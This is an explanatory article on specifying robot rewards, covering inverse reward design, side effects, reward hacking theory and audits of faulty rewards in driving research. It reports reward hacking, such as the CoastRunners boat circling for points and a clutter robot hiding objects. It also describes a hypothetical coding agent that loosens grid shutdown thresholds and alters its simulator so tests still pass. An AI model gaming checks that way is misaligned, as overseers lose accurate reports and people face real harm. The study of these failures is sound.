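# Specifying rewards for robots in open-world settings, and inverse reward design

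## What does a reward function tell a robot, and how can it be wrong?

A reward function assigns a number to each situation a robot can be in, or to each action it can take. The robot's software looks for the behaviour with the highest total. Engineers use reward functions in two ways. A planning robot uses a model of its surroundings to compute a good course of action before it moves. A robot that uses reinforcement learning tries actions and shifts towards those that earned more reward. In both cases, a person uses the reward function to specify what the robot is for.

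The robot therefore does what its reward function rewards, which may differ from what the designer meant. If the function is missing a term, no error message appears, and the robot's score still looks good as it learns to do something slightly different from the job. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text on the field, recommends that engineers log the real measures of a task separately from the training reward.

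*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a different remedy: the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, not as the definition of it. Explaining the method requires some terms, most of them from older work on planning and learning.

### States, actions and totals

The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a version with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after the robot acts, a reward function, and a horizon, which is the number of steps the robot has. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The parts other than the reward function make up the environment.

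A policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives the probability of each action for every state and time step. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Because transitions may be random, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, an average over the trajectories it could produce.

Designers rarely assign a number to every state by hand. They pick a few measurable quantities, called features, and attach a weight to each. The reward for a trajectory ξ is then a weighted sum:

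r(ξ; w) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Each φ is a feature count, such as the number of steps on grass, and each w is its weight. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for reaching its target, loses 1 for every step, and loses another 2 for every step on grass. A six-step route along a dirt path scores 10 − 6 = 4. A four-step shortcut with two steps on grass scores 10 − 4 − 4 = 2, so the robot takes the path. If the designer lowers the grass penalty to 0.5, the shortcut scores 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 and the robot crosses the grass.

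The weights determine how many extra steps the robot will take to avoid trampling a patch of lawn. Only their proportions affect its choice, so multiplying every weight by ten changes the totals but not the route. Reward functions that look quite different can therefore produce identical behaviour, and someone who watches only the behaviour cannot tell them apart.

Reinforcement learning mostly relies on the reward hypothesis, the assumption that a single number can express everything people mean by a goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* examines this assumption by distinguishing the task a designer has in mind from the reward the designer gives the learning agent. Even when a suitable reward exists, someone still has to find it.

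### Choosing a reward is a problem of its own

The true reward would capture everything the designer wants. The designer knows it only implicitly, in that they can recognise a bad result. The proxy reward is the one the designer writes down. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to weigh arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic law and much else. They say that in many domains designers cannot make the proxy match the true reward perfectly.

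A proxy that differs from the true reward is not always a mistake, though. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated choosing a reward function as a search problem. They started with a fitness function, which scores an agent's whole life, and a range of environments the agent might face. For each candidate reward function, the agent learns under that reward in a sample of the environments, and the fitness function scores the resulting lives. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average fitness, whether or not it resembles the fitness function.

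In one experiment, the best reward function differed from the measure of fitness. A simulated creature lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each time step it was not hungry, and drinking added nothing. But the creature could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink it became thirsty again with probability 0.1 on each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it penalised thirst even though thirst had no direct effect on fitness.

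Every reward function that beat the best one based only on fitness included a penalty for thirst, and the size of the penalty mattered a lot. Some functions rewarded freedom from thirst so heavily that the creature drank enough but ate too rarely. This kind of extra reward, which guides learning but does not measure the desired outcome, is an example of reward shaping.

The thirst penalty helps because the learner is limited. A planner with unlimited computing power, given fitness itself as its reward, would work out that trips to the water are worth the effort. A creature learning by trial and error has to discover this by chance, and the penalty helps it do so sooner. Sorg, Singh and Lewis claim more generally, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of limited agents. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*,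 call the designer's task the optimal reward problem. The designer judges the agent by one reward function and chooses another to build into it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept this framework but attributed the limitation to the person instead of the robot. Their reward design problem consists of the true reward, the environment the designer has in mind, the set of proxy rewards she could write, and a model of how the robot will behave under each. She must pick a proxy that produces behaviour scoring well on the true reward. Singh and his co-authors could compute fitness exactly and test thousands of candidates against it, but a robotics engineer has no such formula and tries only a handful of rewards in the few settings that occur to her. Her proxy differs from the true reward because people make mistakes and forget things, however good the robot is at planning.

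### Alice, Rob and the lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an engineer, Alice, and a mobile robot, Rob. Alice wants Rob to drive to a target and expects it to encounter grass lawns and dirt paths. She trains a perception system to recognise those kinds of ground, and writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. Once deployed, Rob encounters lava, which Alice never considered. The perception system has never had lava as an input, so its classification is meaningless and the reward that depends on it is arbitrary. Rob may well drive into the lava as a result.

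Suppose the earlier example had a third route to the target, three steps long, with one step on lava. Alice's reward has no term for lava, so this route scores 10 − 3 = 7 and the robot chooses it over the dirt path, which scores 4. If her true reward subtracts 100 for lava, the route is worth 7 − 100 = −93. The regret is the true reward of the best available plan minus that of the plan the robot follows, which here is 4 − (−93) = 97.

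Alice's reward produced exactly the driving she wanted on the lawns and paths where she tried it. A reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same driving there, so even a thousand more trials on grass and dirt would not have exposed the difference. She needed to test the robot in an environment with lava, but she had no particular reason to think of one.

The lava example is simplified, but its mechanism is ordinary and can also affect rewards that a robot learns from people. *GIFT* (2026) gives a household example of a robot learning a reward from human demonstrations. If all the demonstrations involved a paintbrush, the learned reward may assign arbitrary values to scenes with modelling clay, even where the clay and the brush play the same part in the task.

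### Side effects and reward hacking

What happened to Rob is a negative side effect, which is harm that occurs because the reward leaves out something that matters. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. A reward that covers only one part of a large environment gives no value to the rest, so an optimiser will cause major damage there if doing so improves its task performance even slightly. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but she then has to consider other things the robot could damage, such as the electrical sockets and the walls.

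Real products have done the same on a small scale. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house, and another in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. It also describes a self-driving car that passes every test for yielding to pedestrians but splashes them, because driving fast through puddles is the best policy when the car is optimising only for travel time.

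Bad behaviour does not always mean that the reward is wrong. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that would not move. The instruction not to hit obstacles was sound, but the cars lacked the information that edging forward startles the birds into leaving. Engineers later added it.

Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the robot scores high on the proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose. The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a video game in which people try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect success in the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle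 and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for the moment they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the case as reward shaping gone wrong. The targets were meant to guide the player along the course, but they changed the best policy to one that didn't include finishing. Singh and his co-authors could use a fitness function to detect when a shaping reward was too strong, but OpenAI's researchers had only the score, so they had to watch the boat to see the problem.

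Side effects and reward hacking differ in whether the robot does its job. The robot that breaks the vase still delivers the box, while the boat earns its high score through a flaw in the reward and leaves its job undone. A side effect typically involves a feature that never varied while the designer was testing, so its weight made no difference. Hacking involves two features that used to go together, such as points and winning, but stop doing so once the robot optimizes hard for one of them. The distinction is not always sharp. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built simulated versions of the lava world in which both failures can happen at once, because lava produces sensor readings unlike those of any terrain the designer sampled.

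Laidlaw and colleagues have since defined reward hacking precisely, relative to some ordinary way of behaving that they call the base policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earned. In one example, a few autonomous cars in a traffic simulator help to regulate a stream of human drivers. The true reward is less total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under typical human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so a designer could reasonably choose speed as the reward. Under strong optimisation, the correlation breaks down and commutes get worse than they were under the base policy. The definition usefully rules out rewards that were never plausible, such as the true reward with its sign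 reversed. However, it depends on the choice of base policy, and a robot with an entirely new job may have no obvious one.

Both failures still occur. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour, most of them first-hand, and concludes that large models trained on internet data have not removed these problems and can make them worse. It also gives the example of a household robot rewarded for minimising visible clutter, which could hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

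### Open worlds and nuanced tasks

Alice would not have this difficulty if she could list every kind of ground in advance. Much of machine learning relies on what *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025) describes as the closed-world assumption, that all the categories and data distributions are known and fixed from the start. In an open world, the robot meets objects, people or situations that the designer neither listed nor tested. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) treats it as inevitable that the robot's model in such settings will lack the locations and attributes of some objects, and the effects of the robot's actions on them.

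*MessyNav* (2026), a system for robots that clear their own way through cluttered rooms, has to handle two kinds of novelty: unfamiliar objects, such as a rolled yoga mat in a hallway, and familiar objects in new circumstances. For example, the robot may push aside a packaged extension cord but should avoid one that is plugged into a socket. A reward with one fixed weight for "cord" would be wrong in one of these cases.

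The cord is a small example of nuance. A nuanced task has many unstated requirements whose importance depends on the circumstances. The textbook section *Social Impact* describes a delivery robot that should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats, though outdoors it may be unable to avoid running over ants. Few people ordering a coffee would mention any of this. Nuance and openness make each other worse because every new object brings its own unstated requirements, and designers can't realistically list them all in a reward.

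Alternatively, the robot can remain uncertain about the true reward by giving each of several candidate rewards a probability. The starting probabilities are the prior, and the probabilities revised in light of evidence are the posterior. Suppose Rob starts with two equally likely candidates, one in which lava is harmless and one in which it is terrible. Alice then writes a reward that works well on grass and dirt. She could have written the same reward whichever candidate was true, so the posterior is still even. With even odds that lava is terrible, Rob has good reason to take the dirt path.

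## Why is it hard to write a reward for a nuanced task in an open world?

A man in his study asks a household robot for tea. The robot fills a cup in the kitchen and carries it to his desk through the living room, past a vase on a low table and a woman reading in an armchair. A person could do this without instructions, but the robot's designer has to express how good a delivery is as a number, which is hard for several reasons.

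### Attributes, weights and people

The designer will think of the tea arriving, the time taken, spills and the vase, but may overlook the hot cup passing over the woman's lap, the robot blocking her lamp, or wet wheels on the rug. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, divide reward design into two steps. The designer must identify every attribute that matters and express it as a quantity, then combine the quantities into a single number. For driving, their list of attributes includes fuel, vehicle wear and effects on people outside the car. They expect the same difficulty in other physical tasks, whose effects can reach beyond what the designer had in mind.

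Even a complete list needs weights. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points and the designer subtracts a penalty for coming within a metre of a person. The man is sitting at the desk, so every delivery incurs the penalty at least once. If the penalty exceeds 10 points, the robot does best by staying in the kitchen. If it is tiny, the robot brushes past the woman to save a second. No single weight is right, because the robot has to come close to the man to deliver the tea but doesn't have to come close to the woman. *Trajectory First* (2025) reports a simulated example of too high a penalty. Sharply raising the collision penalty in a button-pressing task led an existing learning method to produce robots that never touched the object.

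The two of them also want different things. He wants the tea hot, she wants quiet, and the vase may belong to someone else. For driving, Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and local residents among those with a stake, and point out that the right balance between their interests can differ by region, even for the same car. They found no research on how to measure how well a reward serves such a group. They say designers mostly judge the trained behaviour by eye.

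### Success that sensors cannot easily measure

In a simulator, the software can read off how much tea is in the cup, but a real robot has to work out from its cameras whether a patterned rug is wet or whether the woman flinched. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes scoring a real task as a perception problem in itself. Its case studies mostly avoided that problem by using special equipment or simple checks. One team fitted a motion sensor to measure the angles of a door and its handle, and another used motion capture to measure how fast a four-legged robot walked. A grasping robot compared images with and without the object and read the position of its gripper.

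These solutions may not carry over to other tasks. A small scale under the cup could detect a spill, but no comparable instrument measures the woman's irritation. Visual checks have a further weakness in open worlds. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) observes that even opening a box rarely looks the same twice, because the objects, layouts and camera angles vary. Designers therefore tend to reward only what they can measure, such as speed.

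### Rare rewards and the temptation to shape

The outcome that matters most, the tea on the desk, comes only at the end. A robot learning by trial and error might drop hundreds of cups before it delivered one, so the designer is tempted to add hints to the reward. Knox and colleagues found that this practice, called reward shaping, is extremely common in published work on driving.

Suppose she adds 1 point for every step that brings the robot closer to the desk. A robot that steps back and forth would earn a point on every forward step throughout the run. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested this kind of bonus on simulated agents that had to cross a small grid. No agent learned the task in 20 runs. The researchers calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares could be worth about as much as reaching the goal.

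Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to give hints without this problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that estimates how promising it is, such as minus the number of steps left to the desk. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, a step towards the desk earns 1 point and a step back loses 1, so pacing earns nothing. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the final potential minus the starting one. If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, every completed run from the same starting point receives the same total bonus. The hints then leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further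 assumptions about the environment, no other bonus for moving between states is sure to preserve the best policy.

The guarantee covers the best policy but not what happens while the robot learns. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's tasks, agents had to find a gap in a line of lava, and a potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled deaths early in training. The cause was the rule that potential must be zero at the end of a run, including a run that ends in lava. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava gave an immediate bonus of about 0.5, while the best step forward gave about 0.12. The totals even out over a full run, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this. A potential based on the shortest walkable path did speed up learning on this task. Neither kind of potential can correct an omission in the original reward, such as leaving out the vase.

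A small misplaced bonus can also do great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses a world with three states: a common state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state and usually stays there a long time. In the tea example, suppose a delivery is worth 100 points, the man wants tea about once every 100 steps, and the true reward is −1 for each step the robot hovers at his desk with a cup. To encourage the approach, the designer awards 5 points for each step spent at the desk holding a full cup. A robot that delivers normally collects about 105 points every 102 steps, or roughly 1 per step. A robot that stands at the desk with a full cup forever collects 5 per step, but its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. The result depends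 on the agent being able to reach the goal only rarely but wait at the stepping stone indefinitely, so it does not apply to every shaped reward.

### Tests that many rewards pass

The designer now tries her reward in her own kitchen and living room. If the vase never stands near the robot's path, these trials don't test the vase's weight in the reward, just as Alice's trials didn't test the lava penalty. Suppose ten features never varied during the designer's trials, and each either matters or doesn't. Then 1,024 different rewards would all have passed.

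Tuning makes the problem harder to notice. Knox and colleagues say that designers commonly write a reward, watch what the robot learns, adjust the reward and try again. The resulting reward may work very well in the test rooms but have unknown effects elsewhere. They also suspect that designers train the final robot for longer than the versions they used for tuning. If so, the deployed robot has optimised the reward further than any robot the designer watched.

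Replacing the written reward with human teaching does not remove the gap. People's teaching signals can leave some features underspecified, a problem that *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses by looking for ways to ask about those features.

### Why an optimiser sacrifices what the reward omits

If the reward leaves out the vase, the robot scores the same whether or not it breaks the vase, as with the box-moving robot earlier. If the wide route round the table takes two extra steps, the highest-scoring plan cuts the corner, even if that means knocking the vase over.

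*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned this observation into a general model. A person cares about a set of attributes of the world, and her utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum. The person gives the robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

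A version with two attributes shows how the loss builds up. Suppose the robot has ten points to divide between promptness and care. Each extra point given to an attribute halves the harm from neglecting it, and that harm is 1 when the attribute has five points.

| Promptness | Care | Harm from delay | Harm from carelessness | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
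| 7 | 3 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.03 | 32 | 32.03 |

A robot that starts in the top row and optimises only promptness makes things better at first. A designer who checked on it at the second row would be pleased with the reward she wrote. After that, the harm grows quickly while the robot's score keeps improving.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which such losses have no limit. First, for any chosen level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, some neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, any proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives utility below any given level, whatever algorithm the robot uses. Diminishing returns are enough to meet the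 first condition if utility and resource use are each sums over the attributes and every attribute always uses some minimum amount of resources.

In practice, the possible harm depends heavily on the lowest value a neglected attribute can take. In the table, if the robot's hardware guaranteed at least 3 points of care, total harm could never exceed 4.25. Unlimited loss is an idealisation for a household errand, since a vase can break only once. It is more useful to predict that optimisation will push neglected attributes towards their worst values, and the designer should ask how bad those values are.

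The paper offers two remedies. If the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. This is hard because the robot would have to protect many things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can revise the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. Revision works if the robot wastes no resources, the proxy names the attributes where improvement currently matters most, and the robot changes the world little between revisions. In the table, the person would ask for promptness until the split reached five and five, then stop. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in the model, but it requires the demanding assumptions of both.

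### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when a designer could find an incomplete proxy reward that never misleads the robot. They call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the proxy and the true reward are unhackable, a change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

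Their cleaning robot example shows that some omissions are harmless. A house has three rooms, and cleaning each is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it scores that above cleaning both other rooms. In this example, the designer can leave things out as long as their combined value is no greater than that of any single thing she included.

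The robot in that example either cleans a room or does not. If it can also choose at random, no safe cases remain. Suppose the robot can deliver a full cup, deliver half a cup or stay in the kitchen. The true rewards are 10, 6 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 10, 4 and 0, so both rank the three plans in the same order. Now let the robot toss a coin to decide between delivering a full cup and staying in the kitchen. This is worth 5 on average under either reward. The true reward ranks it below delivering half a cup, which is worth 6, but the proxy ranks it above, because half a cup is worth only 4 under the proxy.

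Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action in each state, so two rewards that differ at all in their trade-offs will rank some policies differently. Considering only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones does not help, because both sets still allow small continuous adjustments in every direction.

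The result changes if the robot chooses from a finite set of policies, such as twenty fixed routes. Useful unhackable proxies then always exist, subject to a small technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added to the original theorem. This guarantee doesn't cover a robot that learns by making small adjustments to the probabilities of its actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that a definition which rules out nearly every proxy is too restrictive to be useful. Skalse and colleagues partly agree, stressing that a hackable pair of rewards is far from guaranteed to lead to hacking. Two rewards count as a hackable pair even if they disagree only about behaviour that the robot would almost certainly never find. The theorem rules out a general certificate of safety for incomplete rewards, but a designer cannot use it to estimate how likely her own robot is to go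 wrong.

### How much would a safe reward have to specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a result on how much information a designer would have to supply. It considers rewards that depend only on outcomes and not on how the agent brought them about. The designer fixes a proxy reward in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

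They compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot run by an untrained network falls over and lies on the floor. No tea arrives, but the house is intact. An extremely capable robot that maximises an arbitrary reward is far more dangerous, since it would rearrange the world to suit a goal unrelated to anyone's wishes. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† set between these two levels. Their main theorem states that to stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

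information ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome if it tried. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the best reward chosen without any information. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. It grows as V̄ + σ̄/2 approaches zero. The factor 1/p arises because any one good outcome may be unreachable in the actual house, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives.

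Whether a designer could supply enough information to meet the bound depends on the numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.001 for V̄ + σ̄/2 and a p of one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A designer could supply that much. But for an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. The conclusion that a safe reward is not feasible to write rests more on those estimates than on the theorem.

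The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so a robot that learns tea on the rug is bad learns nothing about coffee on the rug. Human preferences have much more structure. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a reward, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound stays large if the outcomes in a group tend to be reachable or unreachable together. But a group as broad as "tea delivered, nothing damaged" is reachable in almost any house. If the robot could recognise that group reliably, p would be close to 1 and the multiplier would nearly disappear. The argument is therefore more worrying for agents with vast and unfamiliar options than for a robot delivering tea.

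Marklund and colleagues prove that even a proxy carrying very little information can improve on the uninformed starting point, provided that the agent optimises it weakly enough and that some of the policies that look equally promising without that information are actually better than others. Engineers can weaken the optimisation by keeping the agent close to a known policy or stopping its training early, but both measures also limit how much good the agent can do.

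### Can designers patch failures as they appear?

Engineers usually revise a reward as they discover failures. If the robot knocks over a vase, they add a penalty for that. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can typically patch any particular failure once they identify it, and that most known examples of reward hacking have been benign. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care.

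Correcting the reward after a failure works well when the failure is visible, minor and reversible. A puddle on the kitchen floor is all three, and the designer can correct the reward before the next delivery. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results on revising rewards support this. The person must see what is happening, and the robot must not change the world faster than she can respond. The robot must also not interfere with her ability to change the reward or switch the robot off.

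Rewards are hard to write for an open world because so many different situations can make the robot fail. Suppose there are 1,000 such situations, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of arising on any delivery, and the designer patches each one perfectly after it first occurs. After 100,000 deliveries, she will have fixed about 632 of them, leaving 368, and the failure rate will have dropped from 1 in 100 deliveries to about 1 in 270. That is acceptable if each failure only leaves a puddle, but if 10 of the 1,000 situations lead to a serious burn, about six people will have been burned by then.

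In some systems, waiting for a failure before correcting the reward is too dangerous. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The recorded results improve until there is a major blackout. The designer could easily patch the reward afterwards, but until then she would see no reason to do so in her own measurements. Tools that search for failures in simulation can expose some of these problems earlier, if the simulator includes the situations that cause them.

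## How often do experts write faulty rewards?

Patching a reward after each failure works best if people write roughly correct rewards to begin with. Two studies have tested whether they do. One examined rewards from published research on self-driving cars. In the other, people trained in reinforcement learning wrote a reward for a toy problem. In both studies, more than half of the rewards failed a basic test. These figures describe practice in 2021 and 2023, but smaller studies since then suggest the same.

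### Rewards in published driving research

For their 2021 review, Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten in detail and usually had to write to the researchers, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward and the accompanying settings.

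Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping. Designers rewarded cars for overtaking, for example, or penalised them for straying from the centre of the lane, turning the steering wheel or changing lanes. The behaviour they encouraged usually goes with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers in detail, eight of which used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe, although Ng and colleagues had published a safe method in 1999.

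### A crash or a parked car

The review's simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, so a sound reward should give it the higher total. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, show how easily a reward can fail this test. If a car earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and then loses 1 for crashing, it scores 3, while the parked car scores 0.

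The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, used a faulty reward. It gave 1 point per metre of progress, with small adjustments for speed, collision damage and straying onto the pavement or into the other lane. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway earns 500 points for distance and about 3 for gaining speed. It loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the collision, for a total of about 501, compared with 0 for a parked car.

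Knox and colleagues could score both drives under nine of the ten rewards, because collisions seemed impossible in the tenth reward's task. Seven of the nine gave the drive that crashed the higher total. One of those seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

A designer watching the trained car could easily miss this fault. Under the CARLA reward, a completed trip earns 1,003 points, so the car still has an incentive to avoid crashing. The fault matters when safe driving is impossible, such as in a severe storm, and a sensible person would leave the car at home.

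### How much risk does a reward accept?

Two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. But a car rarely has to choose between parking and a certain crash. It usually chooses between parking and a trip that will probably succeed, so the reward also has to strike the right balance between them. Knox and colleagues measured this by finding the chance of success, p, at which driving and parking are worth the same:

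G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for a drive. Rearranging gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

Suppose a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and a successful trip 10. Then p = 5/20 = 0.25, so a car maximising this reward would set off whenever it had more than a one-in-four chance of arriving. At that threshold it would crash three times for every trip it completed.

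To compare rewards with human drivers, the researchers converted p into kilometres per crash. For every crash there are p/(1 − p) successful trips, plus the half-trip that ended in the crash:

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

With p = 0.25 and a one-kilometre route, this comes to 0.83 km.

One of the two more cautious rewards came from a 2018 paper on crossing road junctions. The car lost 0.01 per time step and 10 for a crash, and gained 1 for getting across. For a crossing of about 20 metres, Knox and colleagues estimated totals of −10.1 for a crash, −1 for staying put and 0.8 for success. Crossing and staying put therefore score equally on average when the chance of success is p = 9.1/10.9 = 0.83, or one crash every 0.11 km. For the other cautious reward, the strictest of the nine, the break-even rate was about one crash per kilometre.

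The researchers compared the rewards against an estimated crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, which they calculated by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed crashes about 2,000 times as often as this estimate.

No reasonable change in the assumed speeds and route lengths would close a gap of that size. A better objection is that designers may have good reason to keep the crash penalty low, because an untrained car crashes constantly and a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers should keep the true penalty fixed but start training with a smaller one and raise it as the driving improves. Another limitation is that researchers wrote most of these rewards for simulators, so the review is good evidence about research habits but weak evidence about the rewards in commercial cars.

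The two comparisons are among eight sanity checks that designers can run on a reward. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward guides behaviour as well as measuring outcomes, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 examined closely discussed its safety |
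| Order of preference | The reward ranks two outcomes differently from people | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | The trained agent scores well through unwanted behaviour | No catastrophic cases |
| Missing attributes | The reward omits something that matters, such as passenger comfort | No count |
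| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same thing, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until the agent performs well | All 8 whose designers described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward or related settings | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues suggest that catastrophic loopholes may be absent because designers saw and removed them during trial and error. That would also explain why the remaining faults were hard to detect by observation.

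### Thirty people and four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92 per cent had used trial and error for their most recent reward. They also watched 30 people from four American research universities design a reward. These participants were 17 doctoral students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth.

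The task was a 200-step version of the food-and-water grid that Singh and his co-authors had used. The goal was again to avoid hunger. The agent could not eat while thirsty, and it had a 0.1 chance of becoming thirsty on each step. It counted as hungry unless it had eaten on the previous step. In an hour-long session, each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The ten best performers would earn an extra $10.

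A simple reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise matches the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97 per cent of participants added shaping.

Booth and colleagues then computed the best behaviour under each final reward and checked whether it fed the agent as well as the best behaviour under the simple reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The software picked a layout at random for each new agent, and a third of the possible layouts used opposite corners. Someone who trained only the required three agents therefore had about a 30 per cent chance of never seeing an opposite-corner layout.

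A participant known as P25 shows what typically went wrong. P25 reasoned that having neither need was best, having both was worst, and being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger. The numbers express that ranking:

| State of the agent | Simple reward | P25's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

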